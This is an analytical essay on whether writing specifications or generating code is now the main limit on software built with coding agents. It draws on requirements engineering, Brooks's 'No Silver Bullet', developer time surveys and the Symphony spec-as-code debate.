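# Is specification or code generation the binding constraint on AI-built software?

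## Intent, specification and implementation, and what a binding constraint is

To turn what a person wants into a working program, somebody has to decide what the program should do, write the code, and check the result. For most of computing's history, writing the code took scarce and expensive labour. Coding agents have made it much cheaper. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and repeats these steps until it marks the task complete. People usually use one through a product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

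The newsletter Latent Space tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September 2026 launch and described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (Russo, 2026) is by an engineering lead who has not written implementation code by hand for at least a year. Even *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (Lynch, 2026), by a critic of the tools, calls a feature of about 1,500 new lines "relatively simple" after an agent split it into ten subtasks and worked through them.

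If code is easy to produce, something else must limit how much useful software people get. Many engineers now say that the limit is specification, the statement of what the software should do. Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, argues that easier implementation moves the bottleneck to other layers of the work. *The Specification Spectrum* makes a similar claim in a heading, "Generation is Easy, Knowing What to Build is Hard". Others hold that checking is scarcer than either specification or code. To compare these views, we need to distinguish the user's wish, the request and the program, and we need a test for which limit matters most.

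### From a wish to a running program

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants to win back customers who bought once and never returned. She has a list of customer numbers with one entry per order: 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Customer 2 ordered twice, so the list she needs is 1, 3, 4. She types "remove duplicates" into a coding agent. The agent writes code that keeps one copy of each number, and the program returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Customer 2 is then sent a letter meant for people who never returned.

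Her *intent* is what she wants the software to achieve, including what she has not said or has not yet worked out. The *true requirements* are the conditions the software must meet to serve her purpose. Here, the output must list every customer who ordered, without repeats, and nobody else. A *specification* is any statement of required behaviour that she gives to the builder. Hers was two words long, but it could have been a document, a test (for the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 the program must return 1, 3, 4) or a logical formula. The *implementation* is the code and what it does when it runs.

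The *intent gap* is the distance between what the user wants and what the program does. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates the term with the same "remove duplicates" request, but without the shop. In this example, the entire gap is a *specification gap*, the part of the intent gap that lies between the true requirements and the stated ones, because the program does something that "remove duplicates" can mean.

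Suppose the shop owner corrects her request to "keep only the numbers that occur exactly once", and the agent writes a loop that compares each number only with its neighbours. The loop works on a sorted list, but the two 2s in her list are not adjacent, so the program returns all five entries. This time the error is in the code rather than the request. It is an *implementation gap*, the part of the intent gap between the stated requirements and the program's behaviour. A programmer who had never met the shop owner could find this error by running the program and comparing the output with her sentence, but could not have found the earlier mistake that way.

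Her original request was *underspecified*, meaning that several materially different programs would satisfy it. *Clarification*, in which the agent asks the user questions to settle what the request leaves open, would have helped. She could easily have answered "Should customer 2 appear once or not at all?" Other omissions are harder to resolve by asking. Suppose a customer placed one order and cancelled it within the hour. The owner may have no view on whether that customer belongs on the list until she sees the name there and objects. Her objection reveals an *unstated preference*, which is something the user wants, or would want on seeing the alternatives, but did not mention in the request.

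### Requirements concern the world, specifications concern the machine

The shop owner cares about customers coming back, but the program only handles numbers. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that studies what systems are for, defines this difference precisely. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) defines a requirement as a desired relationship among things in the environment, the part of the world where the software will affect people. A specification describes how the machine behaves at its interface with that environment.

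Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo has two requirements: nobody should enter without paying, and anybody who has paid should be able to enter. Both are about people entering the zoo, but the software receives no signal when someone enters. It receives signals only when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send only signals that lock or unlock the barrier.

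Take the rule against free entry. In numbers, entries must never exceed coins. The software cannot make anyone insert a coin, so it has to prevent entries, which it cannot detect. Two facts about the turnstile bridge the difference. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never exceed pushes. And nobody can push a locked barrier. If the software keeps pushes from exceeding coins, then

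entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins,

and the zoo has what it wants. The rule for the machine is therefore to lock the barrier whenever pushes have caught up with coins, and to keep it locked until another coin arrives. Even the deadline comes from the world. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before the next push, so the software has 760 milliseconds to lock.

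Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the general pattern as

E, S ⊢ R.

The requirement (R) follows from the properties of the environment (E) and the specification (S) together. Correct software can therefore fail if E is false. For example, if two visitors can squeeze through on one push, the zoo loses money even though the program behaves exactly as specified. Jackson separates such failures from programming errors. He attributes them to developers failing to identify the *true requirements*, expressing them obscurely, or connecting them to the machine through faulty reasoning about the world.

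Two details of the turnstile example are relevant to coding agents. First, software can meet the deadline by locking the barrier at once or by waiting almost the full 760 milliseconds. Jackson and Zave prefer waiting, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary, but a builder who knew only the deadline would have no reason to wait. Second, they ask whether the requirement is about a turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits, in which case the developers might recommend free entry or selling the land. They answer that somebody has to decide, and write down which events in the world the requirement is about.

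A specification in their strict sense gives a programmer everything needed to build the machine without knowing anything about zoos. Requests to coding agents seldom come close. They mix wishes about the world with instructions about the program, and the agent has to supply the facts that connect the two. The looser definition of specification, any statement of required behaviour, therefore suits them better. Mastykarz gives the example of a request to "add a button" in a large organisation, which raises the questions of which service owns the function, which security rules apply, and how the change will affect downstream systems. Most of the answers are facts that belong to E in Jackson's formula. A weekend project has few such facts, and Mastykarz thinks this is why the same model can seem magical there and merely helpful inside a company.

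### Verification and validation

*Verification* is checking that a program meets its specification. *Validation* is checking that a specification, or a program, matches what the user wants. Course slides from UC Irvine, which draw on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

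Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides the work more finely, into four checks:

- Does the program satisfy its specification?
- Does the specification satisfy the requirements, given the assumed facts about the world?
- Did the analysts discover all the relevant requirements?
- Did they discover all the relevant facts about the world?

His example is a door that should admit only authorised people. The specification requires the door to unlock when someone enters a valid password. This works in an office, where staff remember their passwords and keep them private. In a care home, where residents forget and share theirs, the same program lets in unauthorised people even though it still meets its specification.

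Easterbrook counts the first two checks as verification. Under the narrower definition above, only the first qualifies, and the other three test for specification gaps. He points out that a sufficiently precise specification makes the first check objective, and that a machine could conceivably carry it out. The search for missing requirements has no such document to work from, because comparing the program with the specification cannot reveal a requirement that the specification omits.

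### The test for a binding constraint

A *binding constraint* is the input that would raise output most if it were relaxed while the others were held fixed. We can find it by relaxing one input at a time and measuring the change in output. For software, output has to mean programs that serve their users rather than lines of code, since an agent can produce any number of lines.

Take a team in which a product manager decides what each feature should do, agents code it, and reviewers check it.

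| Stage | Hours per feature | Hours available per week | Features possible per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Coding | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Checking | 10 | 60 | 6 |

The team ships four features a week. Coding takes the most time, at 30 of the 45 hours each feature requires, but more coding hours would not increase output. Checking may well be the hardest stage if the features handle payment data and only a security specialist can judge them, but the specialists have 60 hours a week and need only 40. Deciding takes the least time, yet it is the binding constraint, because ten more hours from the manager would raise output from four features a week to six. Evidence that a stage is difficult or takes most of the working week therefore does not show that it limits output.

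At six features a week, deciding and checking both limit the team, so adding hours raises output only if both get more.

Two inputs can also limit output at the same time, to different degrees. Let *s* be the chance that a specification captures the true requirements and *b* the chance that the program meets its specification. If the two are independent, and a program that fails on either count is useless, the share of useful programs is *s* × *b*. With *s* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.9, the share is 0.45. Raising *s* by 0.1 brings it to 0.54, while raising *b* by 0.1 brings it only to 0.50, so both inputs matter but specification matters more. The gain from a given improvement in *s* is proportional to *b*, so each advance in coding makes a good specification worth more. Cost can reverse the ranking, though. If the improvement in *s* costs twice as much as the one in *b*, the money that would add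 0.05 to the share through *b* would add only 0.045 through *s*.

The economists Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, developed this way of thinking for poor countries whose governments face long lists of desirable reforms and can carry out only a few. They write the effect of changing one distortion, such as a tax, as

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ.

Here u is the welfare of the average person, τⱼ is the size of distortion j, and λⱼ is the direct gain from reducing it slightly. Each distortion also changes the gap between what other activities are worth to society (μᵢˢ) and to the private people who carry them out (μᵢᵖ), and the sum adds up these side effects. Several constraints can have a positive λ at once. The most binding is the one with the largest λ, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily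 may gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if its firms see little worth investing in.

Side effects can shrink a gain or turn it into a loss. Easier coding might do this if it leads to more unwanted features whose code reviewers still have to read. Hausmann and colleagues consider these side effects nearly impossible to work out in advance, and recommend acting where the direct effect is probably large.

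It is also hard to measure the right input. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, describe how Ghana expanded schooling after 1970 while its income per person stagnated. This could mean that something other than skills held the country back. However, they also report that in many developing countries pupils finished school having learned little, so years in class overstated their skills. The length of a specification can mislead in the same way, because a long one may still leave the most important question unanswered.

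A clean version of the test for coding agents would give one agent the same task with a vague request and with a complete one, then keep the request fixed and change the agent. Most measurements of progress vary only the agent. METR, an evaluation group, measures tasks by how long they take human experts and estimates the longest ones an agent can complete with a given reliability. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are "self-contained and well-specified" by design, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. The results are strong evidence that implementation has become easier, but they cannot show how much useful software agents produce when the request is as vague as "remove duplicates".

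### Three claims inside the thesis

The thesis that specification is now the binding constraint combines three claims, and each could be false while the others were true.

One claim is that deciding what to build takes more effort than writing the code, as Frederick Brooks argued in the 1980s. Few of the questions that Mastykarz's button raises, for example, are about code. But deciding could take a large share of the effort without being the binding constraint, as the team's timetable shows.

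Another is that agents choose badly where the request leaves something open, which isn't obvious. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers have always relied on other people's code with little more than a short description and many unwritten assumptions, and that a model's guess about what a developer wants is sometimes brilliant. If the model usually guesses what the user would have picked, underspecification does little harm and saves a lot of typing.

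The thesis also depends on agents being unable to reliably make up for a requirement the user left out. An agent might infer the requirement from the surrounding files, ask about it, or build a rough version that lets the user notice what is wrong. To the extent that these methods work, they narrow the specification gap without the user writing a better specification, and the human effort spent on specifying is no longer the scarce input.

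Even if all three claims are true, checking could be the tighter limit, as it would be for the team above if its manager had forty hours a week instead of twenty.

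## How much of software work is deciding what to build

The idea that deciding what to build is harder than writing the code is at least forty years old. In the 1980s many people hoped that new languages, better tools or artificial intelligence would make software costs fall as fast as hardware costs. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. His argument depends on a claim about how programmers spend their time, which surveys can partly test.

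### Brooks's argument

Brooks sorts the difficulties of software into essence and accident, terms he takes from Aristotle. The essence is the program's design, apart from any programming language: its data, the relationships among the data, its algorithms and the calls between its functions. Accidents are difficulties that accompany the work today but aren't inherent in it, such as a clumsy language or a slow computer. In the shop owner's program, the rule that a customer with two orders stays off the list is essential, while the brackets and indentation that a particular language requires are accidental.

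Brooks argues that the biggest past gains all came from removing accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which most observers credited with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, freed programmers from thinking about the registers and bits of a particular machine. Time-sharing, which let people work with a computer interactively, ended waits so long that programmers forgot what they had been thinking. Environments such as Unix gave programs common file formats, so one program could use another's output. Each of these gains has a limit. For example, once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second, people cannot notice any further improvement.

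Brooks gives four reasons why the essence does not shrink in the same way. Software has more distinct parts for its size than perhaps anything else people make. It has to conform to institutions and systems that other people designed, often arbitrarily. Users keep asking for changes to it. And no single drawing can show its structure the way a floor plan shows a building's. A better programming language might state a complicated payroll rule more briefly, but the rule would be just as complicated.

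Eliminating every accident would make programmers ten times as productive only if accidents made up more than nine tenths of all effort, and Brooks doubted that they did. Better ways of expressing a program could therefore bring only marginal gains, because the hard thing is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". Even a perfect proof that a program meets its specification would leave what he considered the hardest part, arriving at a complete and consistent specification. He thought clients could not produce one in advance, and recommended prototypes.

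Brooks offers no measurements to support his claim that conceptual work takes most of the time, which he introduces with the words "as I believe". In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, a chapter from 1995, he calls the split between conceptual and accidental work a question of fact. He puts the accidental part at "about half or less" of the total but says this is only his opinion.

### The ceiling on the gain

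*Against essential and accidental complexity*, an essay that a programmer wrote in 2020, identifies Brooks's arithmetic as a form of Amdahl's law. The law comes from computer design and gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a job. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. If a share *p* of it goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the new time is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so

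speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share of the work that gets faster (*p*) | Speed-up if that part goes 5 times faster | Speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.92 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.57 | 10 |

Based on the figures in the top row, even instant coding would only let a programmer finish nine weeks' work in eight, while the bottom row's figures would let them finish ten weeks' work in one. Brooks's 1995 estimate implies a maximum speedup of about 2x.

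The 2020 essay puts the accidental share of ordinary work "far above" nine tenths, which would make the maximum gain much larger. In one of its examples, a job downloading and classifying server logs, almost none of the work was conceptual, and a more uniform log format would have made the code unnecessary. Another job was to produce queries and charts showing how efficiently a company's software used its machines. The essay's author does not believe the essential part of that job exceeded 1%, so removing the rest would allow a hundredfold gain.

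The essay also argues that nobody can know the ceiling in advance, because people don't attempt work with too much accidental difficulty. In 1986 a consumer software company would not have considered collecting and searching data on the scale of those queries, so that effort could not have appeared in anyone's estimate of how programmers spend their time. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but when code becomes easier to produce, people ask for different software, and the share of time programmers spend on each kind of work changes.

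History supports the essay's case against Brooks's claim that the accidental difficulties of software work had nearly all been removed. Brooks expected little from faster hardware or better tools. Yet more than a decade later, as the essay recounts, the Windows 2000 team had 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers and could merge only about 100 changes on a good day, largely because its tools for combining code were poor. Better version control and automated builds later removed that limit.

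The two examples are weaker evidence about how long deciding takes. The programmer was answering questions about systems they already understood and had no client to consult. Building a payroll system for a company with several unions would involve far more deciding, so no single value of *p* can describe all software work.

### How developers spend the week

The most detailed recent survey comes from Microsoft. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports complete responses from 484 developers in India and the United States, about 8% of the 6,000 invited at random in June and July 2024. The developers reported how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the previous five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12% of their time, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. The week may not have been typical,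 since Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive.

Other studies' estimates of the share of time spent coding range from a twentieth to more than half, mainly because the studies count different things. Bakal (2026) collects several of these studies in *Knowledge Activation*. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) adds a small field study done since AI tools came into use.

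| Study | People and method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 484 Microsoft developers, self-reported hours | Coding new features | 11% |
| IDC, 2024 | Survey with eight categories of activity | Application development | 16% |
| *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* | 21 developers, regular working week | Writing code | 29% |
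| JetBrains, 2025 | Survey of 24,534 developers | Coding, including debugging and refactoring | Over 60% of the time, for 46% of developers |
| Minelli and colleagues | Recorded sessions in a programming tool | Editing code | About 5% of activity |
| Xia and colleagues | 78 professionals observed for 3,148 hours | Understanding existing programs | About 58% |

The 60% in the JetBrains result is a threshold that nearly half of the developers exceeded, not an average. JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025) is based on answers from 194 countries, collected between April and June 2025. A developer exactly at the threshold would have a ceiling of 2.5, compared with 1.12 for coding in the Microsoft survey. Much of that difference depends on what counts as coding. In the field study, adding debugging (14%) and running tests (10%) to writing code raises the share from 29% to 53%,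 and the ceiling from 1.4 to 2.1.

Some of the most widely repeated figures are poorly supported. A survey by IDC, a market research firm, found that developers spend 16% of their working time on coding and 13% on security, up from 8% a year earlier (Danshyna, 2025, *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding*). Bakal treats an identical 16% from the software company Atlassian as independent confirmation, but Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* mentions the number only in passing, so it may be IDC's figure again. Amazon Web Services said that developers code for "just one hour per day" while announcing a product meant to take over their other tasks (Lake, 2024, *Amazon says developers spend 'just one hour per day' on actual coding*).

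Older studies also differ on how much of developers' time goes to coding. Meyer, Fritz and colleagues (2018) cite an early diary study in which coding took most of the time, and another in which developers mostly read documentation. But in recent studies that count only the writing of code, it consistently takes well under half of a developer's week.

### The missing category

Developers don't necessarily spend the rest of their time deciding what to build. The sixteen activities in the Microsoft survey include technical presentations and monitoring dashboards, but not requirements work. Amazon's account of the other seven hours also omits requirements work. It lists learning codebases, documentation, testing, deployment, troubleshooting and security flaws.

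Some of the time spent deciding what to build must be recorded under other headings. *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, analysed 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers about their workdays and found that meetings and interruptions were unproductive only during development phases, and were common and constructive during planning and specification. So part of the 12% that Kumar and colleagues recorded for meetings was probably specification. Counting every meeting and all system design as deciding what to build would put its share at about 18%. Documentation and task management could raise that figure, but many meetings are about schedules or staff, and much of design concerns how a program works internally.

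Kumar and colleagues surveyed only developers without management duties. In many companies, product managers, business analysts and customers do much of the work of deciding what to build, and the survey leaves out their hours.

### The working week with agents

By 2026 agents were writing a large part of the code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they said agents had fully generated about 47% of their work code in the previous month. About 22% relied on agents for more than 80% of their code, and one in five wrote no code without AI help. The 47% is a share of code rather than of working time, so it cannot serve as *p* in Amdahl's law.

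If deciding what to build is the work that remains once coding takes less effort, developers should report spending more of their time on it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) partly tests this. Developers rated, at two points in time, whether an AI assistant made them spend less or more time on each of six tasks. They reported the largest drop for writing code. Reviewing code was the only task on which they reported spending more time overall, while designing stayed close to "about the same" at both points. The six tasks again leave out requirements, so the ratings would not have captured a shift towards talking with clients. But they give no sign that the hours saved on coding went into design.

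The developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), who both build and use coding agents, say that easier code generation exposed work that coding had obscured. "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was," one said. They say easier code generation also created new work, especially reviewing what agents produce. Only the exposed work fits Brooks's idea of an essence that was there all along.

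Complaints about lost time are harder to attribute to either specification or code generation. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) sorts 67 answers from users of coding agents about what had wasted their time. Wrong, plausible-but-wrong or low-quality output came up in 49% of the answers, prompting and steering in 21%, and verifying the output in 18%. Steering is largely specification work. Wrong output could come from either source, since a missing requirement and a coding mistake can both lead an agent to produce something plausible but useless.

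### Time spent and output gained

You could not identify the binding constraint even from a perfect timesheet. Amdahl's law describes one person working through a fixed job, or a team whose members can all do each other's work, and many teams are less flexible than that. The team in the earlier timetable would gain nothing from instant coding, because its product manager's time is the limit. Under Amdahl's law, the ceiling would be three times the current output, because coding is two thirds of the labour.

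Deciding what to build takes 11% of that team's labour, the same share that coding takes in the Microsoft survey. Amdahl's law implies that eliminating this work would raise output by only 12.5%, but giving the manager unlimited time would raise it by 50%. The law would be more accurate if programmers could take over some of the manager's work, because they could then use the hours saved on coding to decide what to build. How much a company gains from coding agents may therefore depend on whether its programmers know enough about the business to decide what it needs.

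Developers surveyed by Kumar and colleagues wanted to spend more of the week on coding (20% rather than 11%) and on designing systems (15% rather than 6%). Those who spent more time coding, relative to their ideal, tended to feel more productive. Design time, measured the same way, had no detectable relationship with how productive they felt. If design had been the scarcer input, one would expect the reverse. However, developers can feel productive while building a feature nobody wants, and the survey predates the wide use of agents.

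Bakal's experience at Yahoo comes closer to improving one input alone, the context that coding assistants receive. The company took engineering knowledge, such as deployment procedures and security rules, that was scattered across wikis, manuals and code repositories, and rewrote it as 87 packages. Coding assistants load these packages when a request calls for them, which supplies facts about the environment that engineers usually leave out of their requests. In a May 2026 survey, the 40 active users estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week, or 6.5% of a 40-hour week. However, half of them also received a more capable model during the survey period, and more than half worked in the business unit that maintained the packages. The figure suggests that missing context takes up engineers' time, but there is no matching estimate of how much time a better agent alone would have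 saved them.

### Essence is wider than specification

People who cite Brooks in support of the specification thesis often treat his essence as the specification and his accidents as the code. His own definition does not allow this. The hard part, he writes, is the "specification, design, and testing" of the conceptual construct. Two of those three tasks lie partly or wholly on the builder's side of the line. The shop owner's program shows how the two distinctions cross:

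| Task | For Brooks | In terms of the intent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a cancelled order counts | Essence | Specification |
| Choose an algorithm that can handle ten million orders | Essence | Implementation |
| Write that algorithm in correct syntax | Accident | Implementation |
| Fix a crash on an empty list | Essence, if nobody had thought of that case | Implementation, if the request covered empty lists; otherwise specification |

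Brooks wrote in 1995 that repairing errors involves both conceptual flaws, such as failing to recognise an exception, and flaws of representation, such as a mistake in managing memory. The 2020 essay casts doubt on any clear line between the two. Brooks counted buying ready-made software as an attack on the essential difficulties of software, and a better programming language as an attack on the accidental ones. But a component that one programmer obtains separately may be built into another programmer's language, and it saves both of them the same thinking.

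Coding agents also do some of the work Brooks called essential. He saw that "automatic programming", generating a program from a statement of the problem, worked for narrow tasks such as sorting, but he found it "hard even to imagine" how it could extend to ordinary software. Agents now routinely generate ordinary software this way, choosing data structures, algorithms and ways of handling errors, all of which are part of that essential work. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also used agents to draft and validate product requirements documents.

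Developers hand over some parts of this work to AI more than others. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compares how developers experience programming with and without AI. They tend to leave design decisions to the AI, but they seemed unwilling to give up control of unit tests, which check individual parts of a program. The study detected no difference in how involved they were in writing algorithms. The reason is unclear, but developers may enjoy devising algorithms or think that AI does it worse.

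This weakens Brooks's ceiling as an argument against coding agents. If agents took over debugging, system design and code review as well as coding in the Microsoft developers' week, *p* would rise from 0.11 to about 0.31 and the ceiling from 1.12 to 1.45. Most of the remaining time would go to other activities, including security compliance, customer support and meetings. Deciding what to build would be among them, but nobody has measured how much time it takes.

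The amount of deciding may grow as code gets cheaper. Brooks observed that in 1960 the buyer of a two-million-dollar computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s the buyer of a $50,000 office machine could not, so he bought a standard package and changed his payroll procedure to fit it. The vendor had made most of the decisions for him. Coding agents lower the price of custom software, and a small business that orders its own payroll program has to make, or leave to the agent, many decisions that it once accepted from a vendor.

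## Whether a complete specification is just code

The owner of that small business could, in principle, write down every decision before an agent starts work. An old objection is that this would save no effort. A complete specification has to define the correct behaviour wherever two possible programs would behave differently. The code has to contain the same decisions, so writing the specification takes as much thought as writing the code.

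If the objection is right, specification and code generation are the same work, so it makes little sense to ask which one limits software. The objection would also count against "spec-as-source" development, which *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) defines as editing only the specification and regenerating the code after every change. Programmers already work this way on a few narrow tasks, such as generating the outline of a web server from a formal description of its interface. Some now want to use coding agents to do the same for software in general.

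### Dijkstra's case against programming in English

The objection draws on *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1979. Dijkstra argued that instructing computers in English would not simply shift work from the programmer to the machine, as its supporters expected. The total amount of work is not fixed, in his view, because communicating also takes work, and a poorly chosen language can make more work for both. He therefore favoured "narrow interfaces", which in practice meant formal languages.

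Dijkstra argues that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that mathematics advanced only when Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole designed formal symbols. A formal text has to obey a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense. He thought the supposed naturalness of ordinary language was the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". The shop owner's "remove duplicates" sounds clear, but the result could be either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4.

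Dijkstra suspected that machines programmable in English would be as hard to build as to use. Companies have now built them, so only whether they are hard to use is still in dispute. His argument about use was based on a machine that carries out instructions literally, even foolish ones. A coding agent fills gaps in its instructions with guesses, which can let the user be less precise or hide that the instructions were incomplete.

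### The Symphony test

By March 2026 OpenAI had released Symphony, a program that monitors a team's list of open tasks and starts a coding agent on each one. The main product was a specification in English, which users would give to their own agent to generate the program in whatever programming language they liked. OpenAI also supplied one finished version, written in Elixir. OpenAI's Zach Brock called the approach "software as a spec", according to Tessl, which sells tools for this style of development.

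The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez (2026), in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, examined the document and found that much of it was code in disguise. It lists database fields with their types. It includes pseudocode, which is code in no particular language, and a summary of settings marked "intentionally redundant" to help agents work quickly. It also gives a formula for how long to wait, in milliseconds, before retrying a failed task:

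delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum).

The first retry comes after 10 seconds, the second after 20 and the third after 40. The sixth would come after 320, but the default maximum limits it to 300. A programmer could copy this line into a program almost unchanged, so whoever wrote it had already done that part of the coding.

Gonzalez then followed OpenAI's instructions and asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, a language she knows well. The result had several bugs, which she prompted Claude to fix. Even after the error messages stopped, the agent that Symphony launched kept running without making progress on her sample task, creating a blank repository (an empty project folder with version tracking). The specification was already one sixth the length of the Elixir program. She argues that making it longer would lead to something like the map in Borges's story that was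 as large as the empire it depicted.

She also cites YAML, a widely used format for configuration files. It has an extremely detailed specification and a conformance test suite, yet she reports that the vast majority of programs that read YAML do not fully conform.

Gonzalez's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than her title. The specification is one sixth as long as the program, and some of the difference must be routine code that contains no decision a user would care about. The build could have failed because the specification left something out or because the code didn't implement it correctly, and Gonzalez doesn't sort the bugs by cause. YAML seems to be a case of incorrect implementation, since people have a detailed specification and a test suite and still write faulty programs. If so, turning a specification into code takes work beyond writing the specification.

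OpenAI's engineers had better results. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* that Codex built the Elixir version of Symphony in one attempt. They also had it build Symphony in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and used the results to find ambiguities in the specification. They count all of these builds as successes but do not explain how they judged them. Because they had already used Symphony for their own work, they could also recognise a wrong guess by Codex sooner than an outsider could.

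A much shorter specification was enough in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026). A language model wrote a 926-word description of a simple coding agent, and Claude Code turned it into a working Python program with no manual edits. That program then built another working version of itself from the same description. Monperrus checked both programs by hand against the description, which could not have revealed a specification gap, and nobody needed the program to do anything unusual. Still, 926 words cannot contain every decision in a working agent, so the model supplied the rest from its training on such programs.

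### What a specification can leave out

Specifications leave out some decisions because nobody cares how they turn out. Panchekha, a researcher who works on formal specifications of web page layouts, gives the example of the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. A few lines define every correct output, but a programmer can compute them with a loop, a stored table or matrix multiplication. In a Lobsters discussion of Gonzalez's essay, one participant makes the same point about JavaScript. Its specification is detailed enough that researchers have tried to derive a working interpreter from it, but it does not cover how to reclaim unused memory, which is one of the hard parts of a fast implementation. Another participant quotes Dijkstra, who wanted a program, a separate specification and a proof connecting them.

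A specification can leave out other decisions because the builder will probably get them right. Panchekha borrows a distinction from early AI research between plans that a machine executes mechanically and plans that communicate. The first kind has to anticipate everything that might happen, while the second can be much shorter because whoever carries it out can improvise and use knowledge of the field.

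We can estimate the saving with an invented example. Suppose the shop owner wants a program to handle returned goods, and 40 yes-or-no decisions cover everything she cares about. Thirty are conventional, such as whether to refund the card the customer paid with, and the agent's default matches what she wants on each with probability 0.95. The other ten depend on her shop, such as whether a regular customer may return a sale item late, and for each of these the probability is only 0.5.

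Information theory measures what she has to convey in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the default is right with probability *p*, the decision requires on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. For *p* = 0.5 this is 1, and for *p* = 0.95 it is about 0.286. Assuming the decisions are independent, she needs

30 × 0.286 + 10 × 1 ≈ 18.6 bits

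instead of 40. A conventional decision costs less than a bit because she can stay silent unless she disagrees, which happens on only 1.5 of the 30 on average.

If she states nothing, the chance that all 40 decisions come out right is 0.95³⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0002. If she states the ten unusual ones, it rises to 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. With a better agent, whose conventional defaults match with probability 0.99, the chance would be 0.0007 if she states nothing and 0.74 if she states the ten. For this program, then, stating ten decisions helps far more than improving the agent by that amount.

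The remaining 8.6 bits are harder to supply because the owner has to know what the agent's defaults are before she can correct the ones she disagrees with. She can read a list of the agent's assumptions or try out the program, but either way validation takes up time she saved on writing. Gonzalez is right that an agent cannot *reliably* fill in what a document omits, and the problem grows with the size of the program. With 1,000 conventional decisions, each default would need a 0.9993 probability of matching the owner's choice for an even chance that all of them match. But many programs are useful even with a few wrong choices, and the owner can correct those she notices.

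### When English stops being shorter

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, prove a more general result about when English is the shorter way to specify something. They start from the amount of information, σ, that the user has to convey for the outcome to be acceptable. English costs at least σ plus a "translation gap", Δ, the extra length that comes from using a general-purpose language in a specialised field. Code costs the same however little the user cares about. It always takes H, the information needed to pick out one exact program, plus the redundancy R of the programming language. English can be shorter only if

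σ < H + R − Δ.

Suppose H is 1,000 bits, R is 200 and Δ is 400, so the threshold is 800. A loose request that needs 300 bits takes at least 700 to write in English and 1,200 in code. A strict one that needs 900 takes at least 1,300 in English, so the user would do better to write the code.

The theorem compares the lengths of texts, but the shop owner cannot write the code at any length. Wagner and colleagues accept that the effort of learning a formal language can raise the threshold. They also recommend using English where the user is flexible and formal notation where the details matter. Symphony's retry formula is a good example of this mixture. Gonzalez treats it as proof that the specification is really code, but an English sentence with the same content would have been longer and easier to misread.

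### Which omissions are safe

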